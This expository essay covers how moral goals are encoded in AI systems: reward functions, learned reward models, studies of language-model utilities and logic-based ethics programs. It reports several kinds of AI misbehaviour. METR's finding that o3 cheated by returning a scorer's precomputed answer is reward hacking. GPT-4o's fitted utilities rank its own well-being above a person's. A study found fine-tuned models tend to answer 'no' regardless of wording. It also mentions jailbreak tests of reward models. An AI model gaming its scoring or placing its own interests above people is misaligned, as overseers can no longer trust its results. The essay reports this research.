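Giving the robot a memory solves the problem of the doors. If its state recorded whether it had locked the north door, the reward at the south door could depend on that. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that reward machines, which track past events, can express an ordering of this kind. It shows the same for formulas of temporal logic, which state what must happen and when.

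Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out when a memory is necessary. If someone's preferences among gambles over histories satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the reward for each event can be the change it makes to the utility of the history so far. Calculating that change may require remembering the whole history. A Markov reward, which depends only on the current event, needs a fifth axiom. Under this axiom, putting the same event before two different histories can only shrink the difference in value between them by some factor or leave it unchanged.

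Promises violate this axiom. Suppose visiting Ann and visiting Bob are normally equally good, so the difference between them is zero. If the robot has promised Ann a visit, visiting her is better. But zero multiplied by any factor is still zero, so a Markov reward cannot account for the promise unless the robot's later observations include a record of it. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, likewise found that adding up rewards is enough only if preferences satisfy an additivity axiom as well as von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

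Adding memory does not help with lexical rules. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) ask when a single reward can rank all policies in the same order as a rule that combines several reward functions, such as one for safety and one for speed. It can do so only if the rule is equivalent to a weighted sum, much as in Harsanyi's theorem about people. Apart from trivial cases, this excludes lexical priority, ranking policies by their worst expected score, and maximising one reward once another has reached a threshold.

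They also found that, with the usual settings for discounting future reward, no Markov reward has a total that always equals the square root of another reward's total. Whether a cautious agent should take a gamble can depend on how much it has already gained, which a Markov reward ignores. A program that gives priority to people who have had worse lives would therefore need a record of those lives. They found too that no single reward function works in every environment for an instruction about what is possible, such as "always be able to return to the start", though a designer who knows the environment can write one by listing the states from which return is possible.

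Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank all policies correctly. They argue that learning systems often fail to find the best policy, so the ranking of the others matters too. If a designer only wants one particular policy to come out best, and that policy takes a fixed action in each state, some Markov reward can always achieve this. She can give a reward of 1 whenever the system does what that policy would do. But as with scoring right acts at 1 and wrong acts at 0, she must already know what the system should do.

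### Is one reward enough?

In *Reward is Enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton argued that intelligence and its associated abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". They meant a scalar reward, which they held can represent weighted combinations of objectives. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) that an intelligent system should receive a list of rewards, one for each objective. They argued that weighted sums miss some good compromises, that a scalar cannot represent a lexical ordering of objectives, and that a single reward makes unsafe or unethical behaviour more likely.

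Suppose a care robot must choose among three plans. One scores 10 for comfort and 0 for safety, another scores 0 and 10, and a compromise scores 4 and 4. With any weights that add up to 1, the compromise gets 4 and at least one of the extreme plans gets 5 or more. A robot that maximizes a weighted sum will therefore never choose the compromise, though a patient might reasonably prefer it to being either miserable or in danger.

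This objection applies to weighted sums, not to all single numbers. A program that scored each plan by the lower of its two figures would choose the compromise, which would score 4 while each extreme plan scored 0. The example also assumes that actual outcomes matter, not just averages. If only averages mattered, tossing a coin between the extreme plans would beat the compromise, averaging 5 on each figure. Vamplew and colleagues have a stronger case with lexical rules, where the difficulty remains whatever formula a designer chooses for the utilities.

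Silver and colleagues also replied in advance that methods for several objectives are special cases, which a solution to the general problem will cover. Vamplew and colleagues answer that the single reward is the special case, since it is a list of rewards with one entry. They are right about the mathematics, but *Reward is Enough* is mainly about how intelligence could arise, and a system might learn to balance many goals because doing so earns more of a single reward. Vamplew and colleagues themselves describe evolution as optimising only reproductive fitness, while the animals it produces pursue food, water and company as separate goals. Their example suggests that one criterion can produce a creature with many aims, but it doesn't show that a designer can write down one that produces the aims she wants. The results about Markov rewards show that this is impossible for some aims.

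*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that a reward function can encode only goals for which all outcomes are comparable and measurable on a common scale, so designers should know what they give up by using one and be open to other ways of describing goals.

### From the number back to the reasons

Even when a score ranks the options correctly, it doesn't show why one is better. In *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019) imagine a hospital robot that can either resuscitate the patient beside it, which will drain its battery, or leave to recharge. If two later emergencies each have a probability of 0.6, leaving saves 1.2 lives on average and staying saves one. A nurse who sees the robot turn away can't tell whether it is leaving to save more people, to protect its battery, or because it is broken, and knowing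 the scores of 1.2 and 1 wouldn't help her. Baum and colleagues think people would stop trusting such a robot even if its choice were correct.

When outcomes are certain, someone who knows the lexical formula can work out the reasons behind a score. A score of −0.4 must mean one violation and a g of 0.6. Under risk, it could also mean a 50 per cent chance of a violation and a g of 0.1. A manager who has to defend the decision would want to know whether the program chose an action that was certain to break a rule or one that only might.

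The designer can reply that the explanation need not come from the final number alone. A program can store the facts and subtotals, then rerun the calculation with one fact changed to show whether that fact made the difference. This is a good reply for a hand-written formula, although the explanation then comes from the stored record, not the score. Learned reward models may have no labelled subtotals to store. Even a complete record leaves out why the designer chose a particular value. She might have assigned 100 points to a killing because of the victim's rights, the risk of a lawsuit, or the loss of public trust. Baum and colleagues would instead have the robot decide by weighing explicit arguments for and against each option, which can also serve as its explanation.

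Correcting a mistake also requires reasons. Suppose the hospital discovers that its program, with a penalty of 100 points, would kill one man to make a serum for fifty. It raises the penalty to 1,000. Killing now scores 500 − 10 − 1,000 = −510 and refusing scores −490, so the program refuses. But if the same program is then used to advise Jim, shooting one captive scores 180 − 1,000 = −820 and declining scores −200. The program recommends declining, and Pedro shoots all twenty. With the old penalty, it would have recommended accepting. A designer who knew that the penalty was there to protect people who would otherwise survive could have limited it to them, which would have left the advice to Jim unchanged.

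## Learned scores: reward models and the moral choices of language models

The hospital that raised its penalty for killing had to pick the number itself, whereas companies that build chatbots mostly learn their numbers from people's choices. A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. Its developers ask people which of its answers they prefer, train a second program called a reward model to predict those preferences, and then adjust the chatbot so that the reward model scores its answers highly. Engineers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback.

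### From human choices to a score

A rater reads a question and two answers, and picks the better answer. The reward model reads the question with each answer separately and gives each answer one number. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, state the usual formula for turning two scores into a prediction:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

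Here r(A) is the score of answer A. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula predicts that a rater will pick A 73 per cent of the time. If they score the same, it predicts 50 per cent. The predictions depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change them.

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If the rater picks A in this example, the error is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If she picks B, the error is −ln 0.27, or 1.31, so a surprising choice changes the scores more. After many comparisons, the model can score answers that no rater has seen. The developers then have the chatbot write answers, and a learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. They usually subtract a penalty from the score when the chatbot drifts too far from its original way of writing.

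A reward model scores the answer itself, not the predicted results of giving it, so it is not quite a consequentialist calculator. It learns from human ratings, and one rater may have thought about consequences and another about politeness, but the score doesn't show which. Developers use the reward model during training, and the finished chatbot doesn't normally run it before replying, so researchers who want to know whether a chatbot judges like a consequentialist have to study the chatbot's own answers.

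### What happens to disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students about college. Some of its answers mention the Pell Grant, an American grant for students from poor families. Suppose eight out of ten raters come from well-off families and find such an answer slightly annoying, 1 unit worse than an answer about something else. For the other two, it is 20 units better. Mentioning the grant therefore does 40 − 8 = 32 units more good in total. But the data record only which answer each rater picked, and 80 per cent picked the other one, so a reward model that fits the data perfectly scores the grant answer ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 points lower.

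The reward model would learn the same 1.39 if all ten raters were alike and each chose the other answer four times out of five. It would also learn 1.39 if the grant were worth 0.1 units to the poorer students instead of 20. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover even the ranking by average benefit from such comparisons, however many there are. The reward model does rank the answers correctly when the disagreement is only random error of the same kind for every answer.

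When there are more than two answers and raters compare every pair equally often, the reward model ranks the answers by Borda count, a voting rule that orders them by how often each beats the others on average. Suppose three raters prefer A to B and B to C, while two prefer B to C and C to A. The reward model ranks B first because B wins 70% of its comparisons and A wins 60%, even though most raters prefer A to B.

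| Answer | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest score, although most raters prefer A to B and A would have won if C had not been an option. The three supporters of A could make A win by pretending to prefer C to B, which would reduce B's average to 40 per cent.

So the score that a chatbot learns from is not a utilitarian sum. Neither depends on who made each choice, but the learned score also leaves out how much anyone stands to gain. One advantage over a sum of reported benefits is that raters gain little by exaggerating. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

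Disagreement can also come from the instructions raters receive. In a dataset that the AI company Anthropic collected, raters judged half of the answer pairs by which answer was more helpful and the other half by which was less harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested the models on "jailbreaks", requests worded to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help.

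| Reward model | Scores the harmful answer higher | Agrees with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, with a cautious rule | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last row shows their remedy, a model that gives each answer a range of possible scores and rates it by a value near the bottom of that range. An answer that is very helpful but harmful has a wide range, so this cautious rule lowers its score. Without the rule, the same model scored the harmful answer higher in 32.1 per cent of cases, which is worse than the ordinary model. The improvement therefore comes from using the spread of the scores, which a reward model with one number per answer doesn't have.

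### When a higher score means a worse answer

Even if all the raters agreed, the reward model would only approximate their judgement. Suppose they tend to pick longer answers because longer answers usually contain more information. A chatbot that learns to write more will improve at first. If training continues, it may learn to pad its answers, and the score will keep rising while the answers get worse. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

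Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one large reward model in place of human raters, trained smaller reward models on its choices, and then selected answers that the smaller models scored highly. As they selected harder, the large model's score rose and then fell. When they generated many answers and kept the one with the highest score, the large model's score followed the formula

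d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the chatbot's usual ones, and α and β depend on the smaller reward model. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, for example, the true score peaks at 2.5 when d is 5 and is back to zero when d is 10. A developer who watched only the smaller model's score would not notice the decline.

In June 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported that OpenAI's model o3 had cheated in about 30 per cent of 128 runs on a set of research-engineering tasks. In one task, o3 was supposed to write a fast program but instead found and returned the answer that the scoring program had already computed. On another set of tasks, where o3 generally couldn't see how the scoring worked, METR found cheating in under 1 per cent of more than 1,000 runs. The results show that a capable system can get a high score without doing what the designer wanted,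 especially if it can read the scoring rule. They don't measure how often chatbots exploit learned reward models, because the scorers in these tasks were ordinary programs.

### ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI

In 2020 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released ETHICS, a dataset meant to measure moral judgement in language models directly. Its utilitarian part consists of pairs of everyday scenes, ranked by how pleasant each would be for the person in it. They trained language models on these rankings with the same logistic formula that reward models use. The best model ranked about 82 per cent of ordinary test pairs correctly, and about 67 per cent of a harder set. Since each scene was about one person's pleasure, the test covered hedonism but not the adding up of pleasure across people.

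MACHIAVELLI, which Alexander Pan and colleagues published in 2023, tests AI agents in 134 text adventure games. An agent earns points for achievements, while a separate record counts deception, attempts to gain power, and harm to other characters. Because the games recorded these separately, Pan and colleagues could see some tension between earning points and behaving well. They could reduce the harm by giving the agents moral instructions. Later tests have given agents ranked rules to follow.

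Neither project examined what a general-purpose chatbot would choose without training for the test. More recent research does, often by offering a chatbot two outcomes and recording which it picks. In these studies, a "preference" means a consistent pattern of choices, whether or not the chatbot feels anything.

### Choices that fit a utility function

Someone who calls a language model utilitarian may mean one of three things:

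- Its choices fit a utility function, so that one list of numbers predicts what it will pick.
- It endorses the verdicts that utilitarians endorse, such as diverting the tram.
- It works out a sum of benefits and harms and chooses by the result.

A program's choices can fit a utility function perfectly without the program endorsing anything, as they would if it always picked the outcome whose description came first in the alphabet. A program could also endorse every verdict in a utilitarian textbook from memory, without adding anything up.

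The best-known evidence for the first claim comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of them. They asked about each pair in both orders. They then looked for utilities that would predict the choices, using the formula

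P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is how much that utility varies from one answer to the next, and Φ converts the result into a probability. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should pick x 84 per cent of the time.

The utilities predicted larger models' choices better than smaller models' choices. The largest models chose in cycles, picking x over y, y over z and z over x, in less than 1 per cent of randomly chosen triples. Choosing by coin toss would produce cycles in 25 per cent of triples, because two of the eight possible patterns of choices across three pairs are cycles. The largest models also gave the answer with the highest utility on more than 60 per cent of open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire.

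Some of the utilities were disturbing. Those of OpenAI's GPT-4o valued about ten American lives the same as one Japanese life, and ranked the model's own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny such preferences when asked directly. They propose changing the utilities through further training. In one test, training on the judgements of a simulated citizens' assembly reduced political bias.

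These results are good evidence that one list of numbers can summarise many of a model's choices. Two 2026 studies examine whether the list also predicts what the model will do when the question changes.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took some of the same outcomes and made each one better or worse in small steps to form a ladder. For example, a ladder might begin with a village getting a monthly clinic and end with it getting a full hospital. They used 100 ladders of seven steps each and compared every step with 30 other outcomes. If a model picks the monthly clinic over a new library, it should also pick the hospital over the library. A ladder passes against a given outcome if the model picks each step at least as often as any lower step.

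On average, 59.5 per cent of these comparisons passed. Larger models did not reliably do better, contrary to what Mazeika and colleagues had found. The table gives the pass rates for models that Ajayi and colleagues tested both with and without written reasoning before the answer.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
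| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

When Ajayi and colleagues asked the models to compare two steps of the same ladder, the models picked the higher one 97.3 per cent of the time, so the failures don't come from confusion about the ladders. A model may pick the hospital over the clinic and yet pick the clinic over a library more often than it picks the hospital over the same library.

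The pass rate is strict, because one small dip fails the whole ladder. On average, a curve that never fell explained about 93 per cent of the variation in the results. But the pass rate is also lenient, because a model that ignored the steps completely would pass every time. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, but its choices showed a clear upward trend least often. Reasoning also made clear trends less common in all three GPT-5.4 models, so part of its apparent benefit may come from choices that respond less to the steps. The results are good reason to doubt that utilities fitted to one set of questions carry over exactly to another, but they are weaker evidence about which models are the most coherent.

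Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked whether these preferences affect how well a model works. They first repeated the choice test on seven models, and the fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of choices that they had held back. Each model then wrote essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. The instructions said that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which was either one that the model ranked highly or one that it ranked low. Three other language models judged pairs of entries without seeing those instructions. Zhou and Ackerman also tried other changes to the instructions:

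| Comparison | How often judges chose the first |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Urged to do its best or not urged | 76.8% |
| Told it is "world-class" or "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause or no cause | 40.5% |

The preferred outcomes made no reliable difference in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. The other rows show that the models could write better or worse, that the judges noticed, and that a funded cause can matter when it is plainly harmful, perhaps because developers train chatbots not to help with such causes.

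Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a model's coherent choices don't show that its preferred outcomes motivate it. That seems right, but the utilities might still guide its decisions when it has to choose between outcomes. A fair-minded judge also has views about which side should win, but she should write her judgment with the same care whichever side wins.

Other recent results depend on what researchers vary. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that models' economic choices rarely form cycles, and that their attitudes to risk differ by a factor of nearly four between model families. It treats consistency about money and risk as separate from whether irrelevant features of a question affect the choice. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026), six models judged offers of flights, flats and hotels on behalf of a user, and their judgements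 were persistently inconsistent, especially across different types of question. A program that books Rosa's summer could therefore get different utilities from a language model depending on how it asks.

### Endorsing utilitarian verdicts

A model's preferences might be consistent and still conflict strongly with utilitarianism. To test the second claim, researchers give models dilemmas on which utilitarians and their critics disagree.

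Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared four language models with people. Their first study used 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans, and the next two used samples of 474 and 491. In dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good, the models were more altruistic than people, as a utilitarian would want. But when a rule conflicted with a better total outcome, the models usually recommended doing nothing, and did so more often than people.

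Most of the models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone who is on an important call when a roommate has a serious problem. A model might say "no" both when asked whether to leave the call and help and when asked whether to stay on the call. Those two answers together don't fit any utility function or follow from any moral theory.

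These biases make it hard to count utilitarian verdicts. If a model leans towards inaction, its answers will look duty-based when saving more people requires someone to act, and utilitarian when inaction saves more. This can happen even if the model applies no principle about killing and letting die, or about double effect. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* avoids part of this problem. It uses dilemmas about self-driving cars and estimates a model's preference for saving more people separately from its preference for inaction.

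Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that replacing the option labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' answers. They argue that earlier conclusions about models' moral judgements cannot be upheld. This is a fair criticism of studies that used a single wording, but a study that varies the order, labels and wording can still find a stable tendency if there is one.

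Cheung and colleagues' fourth study traced the biases to the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the chatbot version of Meta's Llama 3.1 showed both biases, but the version without that training did not. Neither did Centaur, a version that other researchers trained on people's choices in psychology experiments. Chatbot training has several stages, so this doesn't show that a reward model caused the biases. The four models date from 2024, and newer ones may answer differently.

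Group discussion can also change models' verdicts. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), Anita Keshmirian and colleagues had six models judge dilemmas alone and then in discussions among two or three models. All six rated directly harming one person to help others as more acceptable after a discussion. Groups of people show a similar shift because they become more sensitive to outcomes. The groups of models instead became less sensitive to moral rules or more impartial between people, without becoming more sensitive to outcomes.

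### Training on a consequentialist constitution

Developers can also deliberately try to give a model a moral outlook. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) wrote four "constitutions", short statements of principle for a model to follow. One was consequentialist, one was based on Kant's ethics of duty, one was based on Aristotle's account of virtue, and the fourth required the model to accept human authority. They started with a version of Mistral-7B, a small language model, that they had trained to help with any request, however harmful.

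A larger model then rewrote harmful answers to follow each constitution. For each one, Del Pinal and colleagues trained a copy of the small model on 500 of the rewritten answers and 500 examples of ordinary help. They asked each copy whether it would endorse statements typical of different moral theories, including 100 utilitarian and 100 deontological ones, and gave it 240 harmful requests.

| Constitution | Agrees with utilitarian position | Agrees with deontological position | Harmful answers |
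|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 63% | 92.1% |
| Consequentialist | 82% | 13% | 7.8% |
| Duty | 16% | 63% | 6.3% |
| Virtue | 59% | 69% | 4.4% |
| Human authority | 25% | 30% | 15.8% |

The training examples were about refusing harmful requests, not moral theory, but they still changed which moral theories the models endorsed. The effect persisted when all 500 safety examples were about harassment. The consequentialist copy agreed with 84 per cent of the utilitarian statements and 32 per cent of the deontological ones, while the duty copy agreed with 35 and 96 per cent respectively. When the examples were about illegal acts instead, the gap narrowed, and the duty copy agreed with 60 per cent of the utilitarian statements.

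Which constitution was safest depended on the training examples. With the harassment examples, the consequentialist copy gave the fewest harmful answers, at 18.5 per cent. With the examples about illegal acts, 13.3 per cent of its answers were harmful, more than for the duty copy (10.2) or the virtue copy (9.5). It was weakest on misinformation, which those examples had left out, and gave harmful answers to 24.4 per cent of those requests, compared with 15.2 for the duty copy.

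This is evidence for the second claim, that a model endorses a theory, but only in the sense that it agrees with statements. The copies may partly have learned a vocabulary. One consequentialist copy began a sentence with "From a consequentialist perspective" when answering a question about cultivating virtues. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, decided which answers counted as agreement. Del Pinal and colleagues tested one small model, so a much larger one might respond differently. The statements didn't require the copies to choose between options with different totals, so we can't tell from the results whether a consequentialist copy would choose the option with the larger total.

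### Whether a model adds anything up

The third claim is that a chatbot makes its moral choices by adding up benefits and harms, even when the user hasn't asked for such a calculation.

The closest evidence again comes from Mazeika and colleagues, who offered models gambles, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and compared the utility of each gamble with the average utility of its possible outcomes. The two were closer in larger models. The same was true when the models had to judge the probabilities themselves, as with an election. But both people and language models can satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms without calculating anything.

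Mazeika and colleagues could also predict a model's utilities from its internal activations as it processed a description. This shows that the activations contain information about the utilities, but not that the model computed them by adding or uses them to choose. To show that it uses them, researchers would have to change the activations and check whether the model's choices change to match.

The fitted utilities for lives even count against a simple sum. They follow the curve

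U(N) = a ln N + b,

where N is the number of lives and a and b are constants for each group of people. On this curve, going from 1 life to 10 adds as much utility as going from 10 to 100. Saving 10 people for certain is then exactly as good as an even chance of saving 1 or 100. A program that added up lives would value the gamble at 50.5 and take it. The curve may partly reflect how easily a model distinguishes two numbers, because the method infers a large gap in utility from consistent choices, and 1 and 2 are easier to tell apart than 101 and 102. But in that case the utilities don't measure how much the model values each life, and the ratio of ten Americans to one Japanese person becomes doubtful as well.

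A better test would measure where a model changes its answer. A researcher could offer it a choice between saving a guaranteed number of people and taking the same gamble between 1 and 100, then raise the guaranteed number step by step. A program that adds up lives should switch at 51, and one that follows the curve should switch just above 10. If the switching point moved when the researcher reordered or relabelled the options, neither formula would describe the choice. Ajayi and colleagues' ladders test a weaker requirement, that improving an outcome never makes a model choose it less often, and many of the models' choices failed it.

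### Trust in utilitarian advisers

Simon Myers and Jim Everett ran four studies with 2,604 participants for *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian and distrust utilitarian moral advisors* (2025). Participants trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones and were especially wary of utilitarian advisers, whether human or machine. They also expected AI to be utilitarian. The answers from Cheung and colleagues' models tended towards doing nothing, which did not fit that expectation very well.

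This distrust is not evidence that the advice was wrong. Even participants who agreed with an AI adviser's decision expected to disagree with the AI in future more often than with a human. Trust also depends on how people expect an adviser to treat them. A patient who thinks his doctor would kill him to obtain a serum has good reason to find another doctor, even if utilitarianism is true.

A utilitarian designer still has to account for distrust, because advice does no good if nobody follows it. If patients would listen to an adviser that refuses to recommend killing but would ignore one that adds up lives, she has a utilitarian reason to build the first.

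## Methods that keep moral considerations separate

A program that must not recommend killing needs a record of which options involve killing, which a single score doesn't provide. Some researchers have therefore built programs that store duties, intentions or whole moral theories as separate entries. Each program must eventually choose one action, so the programs differ mainly in how long they keep the entries separate.

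### Duties learned from cases

*MedEthEx: A Prototype Medical Ethics Advisor* (2006) describes a program that weighs duties, which the Andersons wrote with Armen after they gave up adding pleasures. It handles cases in which a patient has refused treatment and a health-care worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. For each option, MedEthEx stores three scores from −2 to +2 for how far the option respects the patient's autonomy, prevents harm and does good.

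The program learned when one duty outweighs another from cases that ethicists had already settled, rather than adding these levels together. In one case, a patient refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of an irrational fear of medicines, and the worker should try again. In another, the refusal comes from a long-standing religious belief, and the worker should accept it. The algorithm looked for a rule that covered every right choice and no wrong one. The dilemma allows 18 combinations of levels, and from four of them the algorithm found a rule that matched the ethicists' answers in the other 14. The rule is to challenge a refusal if it is less than fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow any harm or severely violate the duty to do good.

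The Andersons then used the same method for EthEl, a robot that cares for elderly people. *Robot Be Good* (Anderson and Anderson, 2010) describes a first version, which runs on a small humanoid robot called Nao and reminds patients to take medicine. It learned to challenge a patient's decision whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely fail to promote her welfare. A doctor tells the robot when the dose is due, how much harm missing it could do, and how long that harm takes to develop, and gives similar figures for the benefit. The robot then calculates how the duty levels change over time.

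In Rosa's case, the sum of pleasure and pain favored a reminder if her annoyance would last a day and silence if it would last five. Under EthEl's rule, the robot reminds her in both versions once enough time has passed for silence to count as a failure to prevent harm. Her annoyance counts only as a sign that the robot is overriding her wishes. The rule ranks preventing harm above respecting those wishes, so the length of her annoyance makes no difference.

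Taken literally, though, the rule lets any harm override the patient's wishes. The robot would also keep reminding a competent adult who prefers a slight headache to a tablet, whereas MedEthEx would accept her fully autonomous refusal. This mistake would do little damage because the robot can only remind her and email a supervisor, but the same rule would be alarming in a robot that could restrain patients.

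The method needs cases on which ethicists agree, and Anderson and Anderson think machines should make no autonomous decisions where ethicists disagree. Someone must still enter a number for the greatest possible harm. But the robot can cite its rule when Rosa asks why it keeps reminding her, and a doctor who finds the rule too pushy can see which condition to change.

### Testing for intention

MedEthEx could rate a death as a severe harm, but its levels wouldn't show whether the doctors needed the death, as in Foot's serum case, or merely foresaw it, as in her drug case. Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner proposed a test for this in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018). The test requires the agent's utility function and a causal model, which states how each event depends on the others. Roughly, someone intends an outcome if she would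 no longer prefer her act to every alternative once that outcome was guaranteed anyway. In symbols, she intends outcome o by doing a if, for some alternative a′,

EU(a) ≤ EU(a′, with o guaranteed),

where EU is expected utility. Suppose a man plants a bomb to kill his rich uncle, knowing that a cousin will die too. If the uncle were certain to die anyway, the man would leave the bomb at home. If only the cousin were certain to die, he would still plant it. He therefore intends the uncle's death but not the cousin's.

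To apply the test to Foot's cases, we again count 10 for each person who lives and −10 for each who dies. In the serum case, we assume that the doctors could make the serum from the man's body however he died.

| | Drug for the five | Kill for a serum |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the plan | +40 | +40 |
| Score of the alternative if the five were sure to live | +60 | +60 |
| Score of the alternative if the one were sure to die | −60 | +40 |

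In both cases the doctors intend to save the five, because the alternative would be better if the five were safe anyway. The cases differ in the last row. If the sixth patient were sure to die anyway, giving him the drug would waste it and all six would die. The doctors would still give it to the five, so they don't intend his death. If the man in the serum case were sure to die anyway, the doctors could save the five without killing him and would no longer have a reason to prefer killing him, so they do intend his death.

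The full definition applies to sets of outcomes, because people can have several aims. Suppose a welder wants both to finish her sculpture and to burn her partner's hand. If only one of these were guaranteed anyway, she would still weld to achieve the other. She would have no reason to weld only if both were guaranteed, so both count as intended. The definition uses the smallest such set to exclude irrelevant outcomes, but a model with 20 yes-or-no events has over a million sets to check.

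Foot's two cases have the same scores and use the same arithmetic, so the causal model must supply the information that distinguishes them. Whoever draws the model can therefore change the verdict, and the old problem of how close a harm must be to the plan becomes a problem of how to divide up events. In Foot's cave, the potholers intend only to move the man if the model treats "the man is out of the way" and "the man is dead" as separate events, but they intend to kill him if it treats them as one event.

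### Double effect as a program

The HERA system, which Felix Lindner, Martin Mose Bentzen and Bernhard Nebel presented in *The HERA Approach to Morally Competent Robots* (2017), checks an action against a chosen moral principle. Its designer enters the possible actions, their consequences, the causal links between them, a value for each, and what the agent intends. The program turns each principle into logical conditions and tests whether the model satisfies them. Its version of double effect separates Foot's cases as follows:

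| Check | Drug for the five | Kill for a serum |
|---|---|---|
| Is the act acceptable in itself? | Yes | Yes, if the entry is "give an injection" |
| Does the agent intend something good? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the agent intend anything bad? | No | Yes, the death |
| Does anything bad bring about the good? | No | Yes, the death |
| Does the good outweigh the bad? | Yes | Yes |
| Verdict | Permitted | Forbidden |

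To answer the fourth question, the program removes the death from its model and recalculates. The five still receive their drug, but the serum cannot be made without a body. The program uses scores only in the last check, which can rule out an action but cannot reverse an earlier failure. The serum would therefore still be ruled out even if it saved a million people.

HERA also has the doctrine's faults, so it would permit the doctors in Foot's gas case to release the fumes. It can test the same model against other principles, including a utilitarian one, which at least shows the user where their verdicts differ, but it doesn't determine which principle to follow.

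In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017), Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu and Selmer Bringsjord wrote the doctrine in a formal logic that can express what an agent believes, intends and ought to do. A theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs, then tries to show that an action meets every condition, including that its good effects outweigh its bad ones by more than a set threshold. An auditor can check a successful proof line by line. But the logic is so expressive that no procedure can settle every question in it, and the search may never end. A robot would need a time limit and a rule for what to do when time runs out.

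### What the speaker believed

Verbal acts raise a similar problem, because a lie and an honest statement can have the same results. Icard, Bourgne and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts*, store what the speaker believes separately from what is true. Comparing a statement with both records gives four types:

| | Statement is true | Statement is false |
|---|---|---|
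| Speaker believes it | Objective truth | Erroneous truth |
| Speaker doesn't believe it | Erroneous lie | Objective lie |

They test the program on a version of Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*. During the Spanish Civil War, Fascist soldiers ask a prisoner, Pablo, where his comrade Ramon is hiding. Pablo believes Ramon is at his family's house. He first says "Madrid", which is false. When pressed again, he says "the cemetery" to mislead the soldiers, but Ramon has moved there, and they kill him.

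The program assigns −4 to a killing and −3 to lesser harm to a person. Given Pablo's beliefs, telling the truth would score −4, because the soldiers would find Ramon. Saying "the cemetery" would score −3, because they would come back and punish Pablo. Saying "Madrid" would score 0, because he could escape while they were searching. Maximising expected utility therefore selects "Madrid" followed by an escape. The actual result of saying "the cemetery" is −4, so that answer is wrong under a theory based on actual results, although Pablo could not have known what would happen.

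A rule modelled on Kant forbids both lies whatever their results. Since the program also forbids enabling a murder, Pablo may not tell the truth either. Silence breaks neither rule, though the soldiers will hurt him for it. The program also represents two exceptions to honesty inspired by Benjamin Constant, who argued against Kant that people owe the truth only to those with a right to it. One exception covers lies to a murderer, and the other covers lies that prevent something worse. Both permit Pablo's lies. If the questioner is instead a friend who isn't a murderer by nature but has a private motive to kill Ramon, only the second exception permits Pablo to lie.

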